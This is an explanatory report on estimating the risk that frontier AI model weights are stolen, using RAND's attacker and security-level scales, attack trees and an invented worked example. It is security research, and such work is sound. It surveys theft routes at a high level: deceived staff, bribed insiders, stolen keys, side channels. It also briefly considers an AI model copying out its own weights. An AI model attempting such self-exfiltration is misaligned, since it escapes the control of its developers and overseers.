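# Estimating the risk that AI model weights are stolen during outages and partly successful intrusions

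## What is being estimated

Model weights are the numbers an AI model acquires during training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the company that made it. The companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep those models' weights secret. This report is about estimating the probability that an attacker steals a copy of the weights, and how that probability changes when a data centre floods or loses power, or when an intruder has already got through part of the defences.

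Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the combined risk that model weights are stolen during outages and partly successful intrusions. The method described here builds one from existing parts, such as scales for ranking attackers and lists of the routes they take. It must first define "theft", because most disagreements about how likely theft is come from different definitions of it.

### Why theft is possible and why it is permanent

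Weights are stored as ordinary but very large files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, put frontier models in the terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes) and expected them to grow. It concentrated on weights because they hold the results of all the expensive work that goes into a model. As of 2024, training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. A thief avoids the cost of development and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights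 themselves.

The risk of theft is harder to estimate for a model in commercial use than for a single copy on a disk in a vault, because developers load copies onto many servers in many places to answer customers at any hour. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed its main commercial models as running on its own service and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with separate versions for US national security users inside Amazon's classified clouds. Encryption offers only limited protection. The files can be encrypted on disk, but processors ordinarily compute with the unencrypted weights, so a readable copy has to exist in memory wherever the model runs.

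A developer can cancel a stolen API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, but it can't revoke a stolen copy of the weights. The filters and account bans that it runs on its own servers don't apply to that copy either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog rud.is, recounts an April 2026 incident in which contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights.

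### What counts and what does not

From here on, theft means that an attacker has a copy of the weights in a place the attacker controls, and that the copy is complete and readable enough to run the model. Theft is one kind of exfiltration, which means copying data out of the systems meant to contain it.

Sabotage and loss of service are related to weight theft, but neither gives anyone a copy of the model. Sabotage alters or destroys the weights. Loss of service, from a fire or a failed power supply, stops customers from using the model. Loss of service matters here only because the same failure may weaken the controls that guard the weights.

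The theft of research ideas is harder to separate from the theft of weights, since a spy might want both. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate problem, with its own five-level scale and 44 attack routes. An idea can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, whereas terabytes of weights have to travel over a cable or on a physical device. Most of the defences that make it possible to guard weights depend on their size.

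The definition used here excludes imitation. In a distillation attack, someone collects a model's answers on a large scale, against the developer's rules, and trains another model on them. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations* reports that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. The weights were not copied, and the imitator still had to train its own model, although headlines call this model theft. RAND's scope includes "mimicry" of weights as well as copying, which matters when comparing estimates.

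The two risks affect each other. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects tighter customer checks and better defences against distillation to increase the incentive to steal weights, because these measures close the other routes to its models' abilities.

### Five things to fix first

An estimate of the probability of theft must specify which weights, which attackers, what period, what counts as theft, and what condition the facility is in.

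A developer has many sets of weights, which differ in value and exposure. Anthropic sells Fable 5 widely and reserves Mythos 5 for invited users, but according to rud.is the two have identical weights and differ only in the filters around them, so a thief who takes one has both. Anthropic also has a stronger system, Model 2. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without planning to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A model for internal use is probably stored on fewer machines, but its loss could be worse. "It would be extremely bad if Model 2 were to be stolen," Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his commentary on the company's disclosures. The chance that *some* model leaks is at least as high as the chance that the best one does, so anyone giving an estimate has to state which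 of the two it is.

The estimate depends more on which attackers are included than on anything else on the list. A figure that covers only criminals and one that includes foreign intelligence services are estimates of different events, even if both are labelled "risk of weight theft". RAND's scales, set out below, exist largely to prevent confusion about which attackers are meant.

The period matters because the chance of at least one theft grows with time. If the chance of theft is *p* each year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of at least one theft over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, an illustrative 2% a year comes to about 9.6% over five years. Few models stay at the frontier for five years, which is an argument for using shorter periods. A theft should be dated to the day the attacker's copy becomes usable, which may be long before the developer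 finds out, if it ever does.

If an attacker copies encrypted weights without the key, this report counts the attack as a partial intrusion, meaning one that has passed at least one layer of defence without being known to have taken the weights in usable form. If the attacker later becomes able to read the copy, it counts as a theft from that day. Intelligence services may already be collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, a practice ProtoThema describes as "harvest now, decrypt later". In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten some encryption methods, though US officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread.

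A partial copy is likewise judged by how much of the model's ability it keeps, not by its size. A copy missing half the model's layers is close to useless. But engineers routinely shrink models by storing each number less precisely, and a model cut to a quarter of its size this way can keep most of its ability. An estimate that assumes the attacker must move every byte will therefore overstate how long the theft takes.

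Last comes the condition of the facility. Three conditions recur throughout:

- **Normal operation.** Power, network, staff and security controls are all working as designed, and no intruder is known to be inside.
- **Outage.** A site has lost power, cooling, connections or a building, through equipment failure or a natural hazard. The condition lasts until every security control is back at full strength, which may be well after the lights are on. That whole stretch is the degraded period.
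- **Intruder already inside.** Someone has a foothold, which is unauthorised access to some part of the developer's systems but not yet to the weights.

The third condition is a real possibility. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* (2026) that security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack, the chat service its staff use for work, in October 2026 through weaknesses in other companies' software. They were still far from the weights, but an estimate made for an attacker starting from the public internet no longer applied to them. The conditions can also overlap, since an intruder may already be inside when the power fails.

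### RAND's two scales

RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A developer at a given level can likely stop operations of the matching class and those below it.

| Class | Kind of operation | Rough upper size | Level that likely stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
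| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

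RAND treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum, not as distinct types of attacker. It built the framework from written sources and interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed sharply, and added scores for how feasible each route to the weights would be for each class. The levels are therefore organised expert judgement, and nobody has calibrated them against actual thefts.

An SL3 rating means that the defences will likely stop an OC3 operation if one occurs. Converting that rating into a yearly chance of theft requires knowing how often each class of attacker tries and how often the stronger ones succeed. A single rating also does not show how far protection drops while a site is running on generators.

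### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, could not independently confirm the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). She considers that level well below what defending against a state such as China would require.

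Neither company disputed the rating in its published reply. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needs more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter on which government and industry must cooperate. It had postponed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US"). OpenAI told the newspaper that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* had already described some of those layers: offline computers for important technology, fingerprint checks at office doors and a rule that blocks outside internet connections unless they are approved.

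Anthropic's own documents point the same way as the leaked rating, which is a good reason to take the rating seriously. The February risk report aims its ASL-3 protections, the company's stronger tier of safeguards, at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It then names the attackers it leaves out:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company;
- roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks on zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about;
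- "sophisticated insiders".

Despite the adjective, those insiders are defined by access rather than skill. The definition covers any insider who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request access for a limited time. The calculation therefore leaves out the people with the most direct access to the weights. This exclusion may help explain the phrase "just below SL3", because RAND's OC3 class includes insider threats.

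Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) keeps the same boundary six months later. According to rud.is's reading of its appendix on weight security, the company states that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks. It expects stopping them to get harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming from providers whose security varies, and partly because AI capabilities are improving faster than defences. The appendix lists ten controls, including caps on outbound data and a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so an outsider can't tell how far to rely on each control.

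### Whether it has happened

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of one of its closed frontier models. ynet notes that the Financial Times story contains no evidence that Chinese hackers obtained either company's models.

Weights have leaked by other means. RAND counts at least one, and perhaps two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had begun sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. In both cases the developer had already legitimately shared the files with people outside the company, so the leaks are decent evidence about what happens when more people hold copies, but poor evidence about break-ins.

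The absence of a confirmed break-in is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen. A competent spy service would try to leave no trace and would not announce a success, and developers' legal duties to report break-ins are recent. We can rule out frequent, easily detected thefts from the record, but we can't tell whether there have been no thefts or one or two undetected ones.

### The worked example

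From here on, the calculations use an invented developer that has a single frontier model, whose weights fill 2 terabytes, and operates from two sites. The quantity to estimate is the probability that, within one year, an attacker obtains a copy of those weights good enough to run the model. The figures for this developer illustrate how the steps fit together and are not estimates for any real company.

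## Listing the attackers, the copies and the routes

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want from it and how they could get it. For weight theft, it lists the attackers, the copies of the weights and the routes to those copies. Every theft combines one attacker, one copy and at least one route, so leaving out an entry implicitly gives every theft that depends on it a probability of zero.

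### The attackers

The limits on people, time and money in RAND's five classes cover only what an attacker uses in a single operation, but attackers also differ in what they have before they start. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, an OC1 amateur begins with limited professional skill and no attack infrastructure. An OC2 hacker has personal infrastructure, and an OC3 syndicate has a great deal of it but nobody inside the company. An OC4 operation also has the help of a state, which can give its people legal cover and intercept communications. Its 100 specialists include people who recruit informants and carry out physical operations. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most, which are staffed by people with expertise years ahead of anything public.

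This head start makes the price of an attack a poor guide to its likelihood. A way to take control of the Chrome browser remotely might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less, as RAND points out.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same top attacker: about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier AI companies. The draft mainly considers a company close to fully automating its AI research, because a state would then gain most from taking the model or holding it back. It also adds an attacker outside RAND's five classes, an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out, and classes this as a distinct kind of insider threat. The draft contains no defences specific to such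 a model, though Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defences against states to help.

Human insiders also need a separate entry. RAND groups them with crime syndicates in OC3 because the two cost about the same to defend against. But a disgruntled researcher has little money, perhaps no hacking skill, and access that a syndicate would need months to get, so an average of the two would describe neither.

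The worked example therefore has seven entries: amateurs, lone professionals, crime syndicates, insiders, standard state operations, top-priority state operations, and the model itself. In every entry, any state involved is assumed to be foreign and working in secret. RAND warns that weights will be much harder for a developer to protect if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

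### The copies

RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Those are the copies a developer intends to have. A usable inventory goes down to the places where the files sit:

- Training clusters hold the current weights in memory and regularly save them to storage.
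- Checkpoints are those saved versions. Engineers keep them in case a training run goes wrong, and a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model.
- Inference servers, the machines that answer users' questions, probably hold the largest number of readable copies.
- Cloud partners own some of those servers, so their staff and suppliers belong on the list of possible insiders.
- Backups mostly sit idle, and few people have a reason to look at them. Some exist only for disaster recovery.
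- Researchers' own machines may hold working copies. In a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Security*, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' hardware and laptops, though less and less.
- Disks in transit or awaiting disposal have left the guarded machines but may still hold the files.

The last four deserve more attention than they usually get. RAND gives several cases from outside AI in which the main copy of some data was safe but another copy was not. Attackers found backups of Uber's user databases in a less secure environment that Uber did not use for its live service. A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal data on 17.5 million people. Several companies have thrown away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. For model weights, the forgotten copy might be a checkpoint or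 a file that a researcher meant to delete after an experiment.

The obvious remedy is to keep fewer copies in fewer places. When RAND (2024) announced its findings, it listed centralising the weights on a limited number of monitored systems among its priorities, and said that developers had not widely adopted any of the priority measures. The SL5 draft goes much further. It confines weights to "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. But developers still need to move models between buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues require anything too large for the limit to travel on encrypted disks. A 2-terabyte file is slow to steal over a slow connection but fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the limit adds disks in transit to the inventory.

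Copies on inference servers are the hardest to isolate, because customers must be able to reach the servers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for them, with limited connections, fixed software and components that let data flow in only one direction. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so most commercial copies will probably stay in ordinary data centres.

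### The routes

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. It generally required evidence that somebody had used a vector in a real attack. Without that evidence, it included a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that never became public. Most of its examples come from organisations unrelated to AI.

| Category | Vectors | An example from RAND |
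|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had existed for over two years. |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An attacker got into Uber in 2022 with targeted deceptive messages, and talked past its second login check as well. |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The attackers behind the SolarWinds breach forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud. |
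| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through a token that gave too much access. |
| AI-specific | 5 | Researchers extracted the embedding matrices, one part of the weights, of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Over 15 years, 17 malware frameworks used USB devices to reach computers with no outside connection. |
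| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Robbers incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers, in its fourth break-in in two years. |
| Supply chain | 3 | Intruders reached the US retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A spy with a false identity befriends an employee through work. |

One of the AI-specific vectors is distillation, which the definition of theft used here excludes, so the worked example has 37 routes.

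Some routes depend on something going wrong at the target. RAND describes an attacker who deliberately disrupts an important service in the hope that staff rushing to restore it will plug debugging equipment into a system that is supposed to stay isolated. It also warns about "break glass" access, emergency permissions that let a few people, sometimes in legal or operations teams, reach encryption keys that nobody else can. Isolation can also fail without an attacker. One expert told RAND that on classified networks that test for them, unintended connections happened about 300 times a year.

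### How RAND scored the routes

For each of the 38 vectors, RAND estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the results:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
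| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to isolated networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from power use, sound or radio leakage) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the full table, 20 of the 38 vectors score 5 for the top class, and none scores above 3 for amateurs. Nine vectors (eight according to RAND's text) score 1 for OC3 and every class below it but higher for at least one of the state classes. They include side channels, armed break-ins and getting an agent hired. A developer that plans only for criminals can reasonably ignore these nine, but it would then be exposed to state attackers on all of them.

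RAND based the scores mostly on discussions with experts. Of the 32 people it interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and only two specialized in insider threats. The experts first gave estimates. RAND then showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. It encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, and most commented on a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers, so RAND used a rounded "center of mass" of opinion instead of an average. It rejected claims that a route was infeasible for a class of attacker when members of that class had already used it. This is a sensible way to collect judgement from busy people, but a score of 3 might reflect broad agreement on 50%, or a few people split between 1 and 5.

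### What the scores cannot do

The table's definitions assume that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, with only standard protections. Where a route consists of beating a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, RAND assumes that the company has that defence but is otherwise no better protected. The table therefore doesn't give the chance that each attacker steals the weights. Most of the true figures should be lower for a frontier developer.

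RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when several more steps remain. The 5 for social engineering means that a syndicate is very likely to get something useful by deceiving someone. RAND's scores don't cover whether the syndicate can combine that with everything else it needs to steal the weights.

Each score describes one operation, so repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one works. Converting the scores to a yearly probability requires an assumption about how often each class of attacker attacks. The score already includes the attacker's willingness to use a route when theft requires it, at the given cost and risk, so a separate discount for reluctance would count it twice.

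Another problem is that no single attacker has all the abilities in the OC3 column. RAND gave each class the score of its most capable member for each vector, which might be a hacking gang in one row and an employee in the next.

Lastly, the scores date from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific ones. It did not include flaws in encryption and authentication among them, and scored those flaws at 3 even for the most capable states. AI companies have since found weaknesses in encryption now in use, so this score probably needs revisiting first.

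RAND thought its assessment might be too low. Experts with national security experience said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and nobody can collect examples of a method known only to the attackers who use it.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed little about digital routes, such as software flaws and stolen passwords, or about what weaker attackers can do. They also mostly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They disagreed more about physical access, supply chains, human spying and non-trivial access to networks, and most of all about side channels and whether states have large numbers of zero-days. Their views on model extraction, which means working out the weights from a model's answers, ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

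The experts disagreed most about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A midpoint would represent nobody's opinion, so it is better to run the OC5 estimate twice, once on each view, and report both results.

They also disagreed about capping the rate at which data can leave systems that hold weights. One side called such caps incredibly useful and cheap in practice, while the other thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Any estimate that relies heavily on a cap therefore depends on the first view being right about how well caps work.

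When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked similar questions about research ideas, participants rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In the 2024 scores for weights, bribery was rated only 1 for both OC1 and OC2. The likely reason for the difference is that ideas are much easier to pass on than weights. Scores for one shouldn't be used for the other.

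### From SL1 to SL3

The scores assume an SL1 victim, so an estimate for a better-protected company needs a description of the extra protection. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, provides one. It sets out 262 controls, adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general security catalogue. The controls address 31 "high-feasibility" attack vectors and are meant to stop organised crime and insiders. RAND thinks a developer can introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

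In the 2024 table, 29 vectors counted as feasible for OC3 (a score above 1), so the 31 vectors are a different set. Anyone making an estimate should therefore say which list they used.

For estimation, the framework is mainly useful as a checklist. An assessor can go through the routes, find the controls that are supposed to block each one, and check whether they work at every location in the inventory of copies. Counting controls is much less informative, because a company with 255 of the 262 might be missing seven trivial ones or the seven that guard its backups.

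### Joining the lists into a tree

Seven attackers, seven kinds of copy and 37 routes make 1,813 combinations. Most can be ruled out immediately. For example, amateurs don't carry out military takeovers, and taking a discarded disk doesn't require a zero-day. The rest can be organized in an attack tree, which puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. Some branches are alternatives, any one of which is enough, and others are sequences in which the attacker has to complete every step.

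For the invented developer, the goal is a usable copy of the weights. A small tree has four alternatives under it:

1. **Copy the weights from a running server.** The attacker gets into the network through a deceived employee, a software flaw or a supplier; reaches a machine that runs the model; reads the weights from its memory; and sends them out before anyone stops the transfer.
2. **Carry them out.** An insider, bribed or acting alone, has or obtains permission to read the weights, copies them to a drive and leaves the building with it.
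3. **Take the encrypted backup.** The attacker copies the backup files and also gets the key, by stealing it or by breaking the encryption.
4. **Recover a discarded disk.** The attacker gets hold of a disk that nobody wiped and, if its contents are encrypted, gets the key to that as well.

The chance that a sequence succeeds is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, so adding steps helps the defender. Three steps at an illustrative 50% each give 12.5%. If an attacker has several independent alternatives, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail, so it rises with each alternative added. Two at 10% each give 19%. This fits RAND's observation that different kinds of attack often act as independent paths to the weights, so that a poorly guarded extra copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence.

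Drawing the tree also shows which branches may not be independent. The third and fourth both need a key, and one careless administrator might keep both keys in the same place. An administrator's stolen password could help an attacker with the first and third branches. When a step appears twice, the assessor should mark it as the same step, or the sum will count one event twice.

Each attacker needs a separate copy of the tree with its own probabilities. An insider may already have completed the first steps of the second branch. A misaligned model is certain to be inside the network, but it may not be able to access its own files and send them out. If an intruder has a known foothold, the completed steps likewise get a probability of one, and the later steps need new estimates.

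### What a stolen encrypted backup is worth

If an attacker copies the developer's encrypted backup today but does not have the key, the intrusion is partial until the files become readable. How long that takes depends on the kind of encryption, and the warning that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December 2026 is relevant to estimating it.

Storage systems usually encrypt large files with symmetric encryption, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the data. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, one of them published, so that two computers can agree on a secret over a connection that others can monitor. Related methods produce digital signatures, which prove who made a piece of software. The NSA's advice concerns these public-key methods. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency told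 operators of national security systems to list their public-key algorithms, digital signatures and the mechanisms that validate firmware, the software built into hardware.

The government has not disclosed the discovery behind the warning, so this is inferred from the remedies. Experts quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography is increasingly at risk. This public-key method protects much of the traffic between programs on the internet. A US official said the discovery was not the one Anthropic had published two days earlier. Anthropic's result concerned the mathematics behind two of the newer public-key standards, and The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the company found no practical way to break them.

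Symmetric encryption looks much safer. NSA (2022) warned that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key systems in use, whereas MTSI's *The Current State of Encryption Capabilities 2026* (2026), from a US defence contractor, describes symmetric encryption as resilient. The best general quantum method for guessing a symmetric key, Grover's algorithm, reduces the work to roughly the square root. For a 256-bit key, that means about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256, which is still hopeless. (The "256-bit" in the elliptic-curve method measures something else and does not imply the same strength.)

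The weak point is the key's own protection. Many systems lock a file with a symmetric key, then lock that key with a public-key method and store it beside the file. An attacker who took both could open the backup once the public-key method fails. So could an attacker who recorded the whole transfer of the backup between the developer's sites, if the connection used a vulnerable method to agree its keys. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to replace such methods on their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures. Broken signatures would help an attacker pass off malicious software as the developer's own, which endangers running systems, especially enclaves that trust only signed code, but they would not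 open an old backup.

For most thieves, stealing the key will be easier than breaking the encryption. Once the encrypted files are outside, a cap on outbound data no longer protects them, because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long and will pass through any working connection. The key might even leak without a connection. RAND cites researchers who recovered decryption keys from electrical leakage outside the room, with equipment that cost $3,000. The developer can reduce this risk by re-encrypting anything that still depends on the key and then destroying every instance of it. Re-encryption alone does not protect the stolen copy, which still opens with the old key.

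In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam says that whether to act now depends on how long the data has to stay secret, and he includes long-lived intellectual property among the data that justifies it. Weights are an odd case because a frontier model from 2026 will probably be commercially ordinary by 2031 but will still be able to do whatever made it dangerous. In the worked example, a future break in the encryption adds very little to this year's chance of theft, and a stolen key adds much more. The stolen backup should therefore stay on the list of copies every year until the developer has destroyed the key.

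## Estimating the chance of theft in normal operation

In normal operation, the chance of theft depends on how often capable attackers try and how often they get through every step between the outside world and a usable copy of the weights. The calculation is short, and most of the work is in finding its inputs.

### The calculation

Let *N* be the number of serious attempts a year. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the chance that an attacker completes each step, given that the same attacker has completed all the earlier ones. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is the product of the steps:

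*s* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, if one attempt's outcome does not affect the next.

Suppose the invented developer faces four serious attempts a year, and that each has to pass through four steps. These figures are illustrative:

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a foothold | 0.5 | 50% |
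| Reach the systems that hold the weights | 0.2 | 10% |
| Read the weights unencrypted | 0.3 | 3% |
| Get them out | 0.2 | 0.6% |

Each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, so with four attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2.4%. Multiplying 4 by 0.6% gives almost the same answer, but this method overstates the chance when the numbers are larger. With 100 attempts it would give 60%, while the correct figure is 45%.

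The steps roughly follow the tree's first branch, in which an attacker copies the weights from a running server. A full estimate would repeat the calculation for the other branches and for each class of attacker, because a single average can hide large differences between attackers. If three of the four attempts came from criminals with a 0.1% chance of success each, and the fourth came from a state with a 2.1% chance, the total risk would still be about 2.4%. But almost 90% of it would come from the state, so better protection against criminals would barely reduce the total.

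The word "serious" also needs a definition. Large companies receive a constant stream of automated probes and crude phishing emails. Counting all of these gives a far larger *N* and a far lower chance of a foothold than counting only planned operations against the weights. Either definition works, but using one for *N* and the other for the chance of a foothold can make the result wrong by a factor of thousands.

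The 0.2 probability of reaching the weights applies only to attackers who already have a foothold. They are probably more skilled than the average attacker who tries, so a figure for all attackers would be too low. Each later probability should likewise be estimated only for attackers who completed the earlier steps, especially if one weakness lets an attacker through several steps at once.

### What the inputs can and can't show

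Records of past attacks are the natural place to start. They are most useful for estimating the early steps, because stolen passwords and exploited software flaws are common in every industry. Even for these steps, the records are biased. A company's own logs miss successful intrusions that went unnoticed, so the estimated chance of gaining a foothold comes out too low. News reports make it too high because they rarely cover failed attacks.

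The record is very weak evidence about the yearly chance of a complete theft of weights. Suppose four similar developers had each gone four years without a confirmed theft, for a total of 16 developer-years. If each developer's true chance of theft were 2.4% a year, the probability of seeing no thefts in that time would be 68%. If the true chance were 17% a year, the probability would still be 5%. And if only half of all thefts were ever discovered, a true chance of about 34% a year would also give a 5% probability of a clean record.

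Assuming that half stay hidden is not extreme. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, reports a workshop poll of ten people, who gave a 46.9% chance that if a foreign state stole US frontier weights, the US government would find out within a month. Public confirmation would presumably be even less likely.

Expert judgement fills some of the gap. RAND's scores are the best-known example for weight theft, but they assume a weakly protected victim, so they would need adjusting before being used in the table above. Experts can also reason about defences that have no publicly known attacks against them. But those who know most about state operations are often the least free to discuss them, and people tend to be overconfident when estimating probabilities.

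The number of attempts is probably the weakest input. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of completing a step. This is partly because quantities like these, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. In the worked example, experts might argue about whether the probability of 0.2 should be 0.1 or 0.4, but one could reasonably replace the 4 attempts with 40.

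### A six-step method

The nine-expert study applied a general method from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, designed it to estimate the harm that people do with AI's help, such as the yearly cost of AI-assisted ransomware. Most of it carries over to weight theft:

1. Choose the scenarios. The team combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 combinations in its cyber example, and kept a small set using history and plausibility.
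2. Build a model of each scenario from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing each step, and the damage. For weight theft, the first two multiply to give *N*, and the damage drops out.
3. Estimate a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. This relies on historical rates, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what AI models can do. The team mostly used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
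5. Ask experts how a model at each level of ability would change each figure.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The second step requires deciding how detailed the questions should be. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and they show which step of an attack holds the attacker back. But each expert may imagine a different attack when answering them, so the combined figures may not describe any attack that could happen. A broad question, such as whether a state could gain a foothold, lets experts draw on everything they know. Murray and colleagues split each step of an attack until an expert can estimate it, and leave out steps that an attacker could skip or that repeat an earlier obstacle.

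They also distinguish routes that an attacker can try in turn from routes where choosing one rules out the others. In their example of the second kind, an attacker can get data out through a disguised network channel or on an insider's USB drive, but once the attacker has tried one, the risk of exposure rules out the other. If each route had a 0.2 chance of success in the worked example, an attacker limited to one would have a 0.2 chance of completing the last step. Being able to try both would raise that chance to 0.36 and nearly double the yearly risk.

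The fifth step uses a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, each expert privately revises their own, and the organisers combine the revised answers. For every figure, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

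In a typical question, the expert assumes that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, then estimates how likely a given group of attackers with that model would be to complete a given step. The team aims for about five levels of difficulty per figure, so one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

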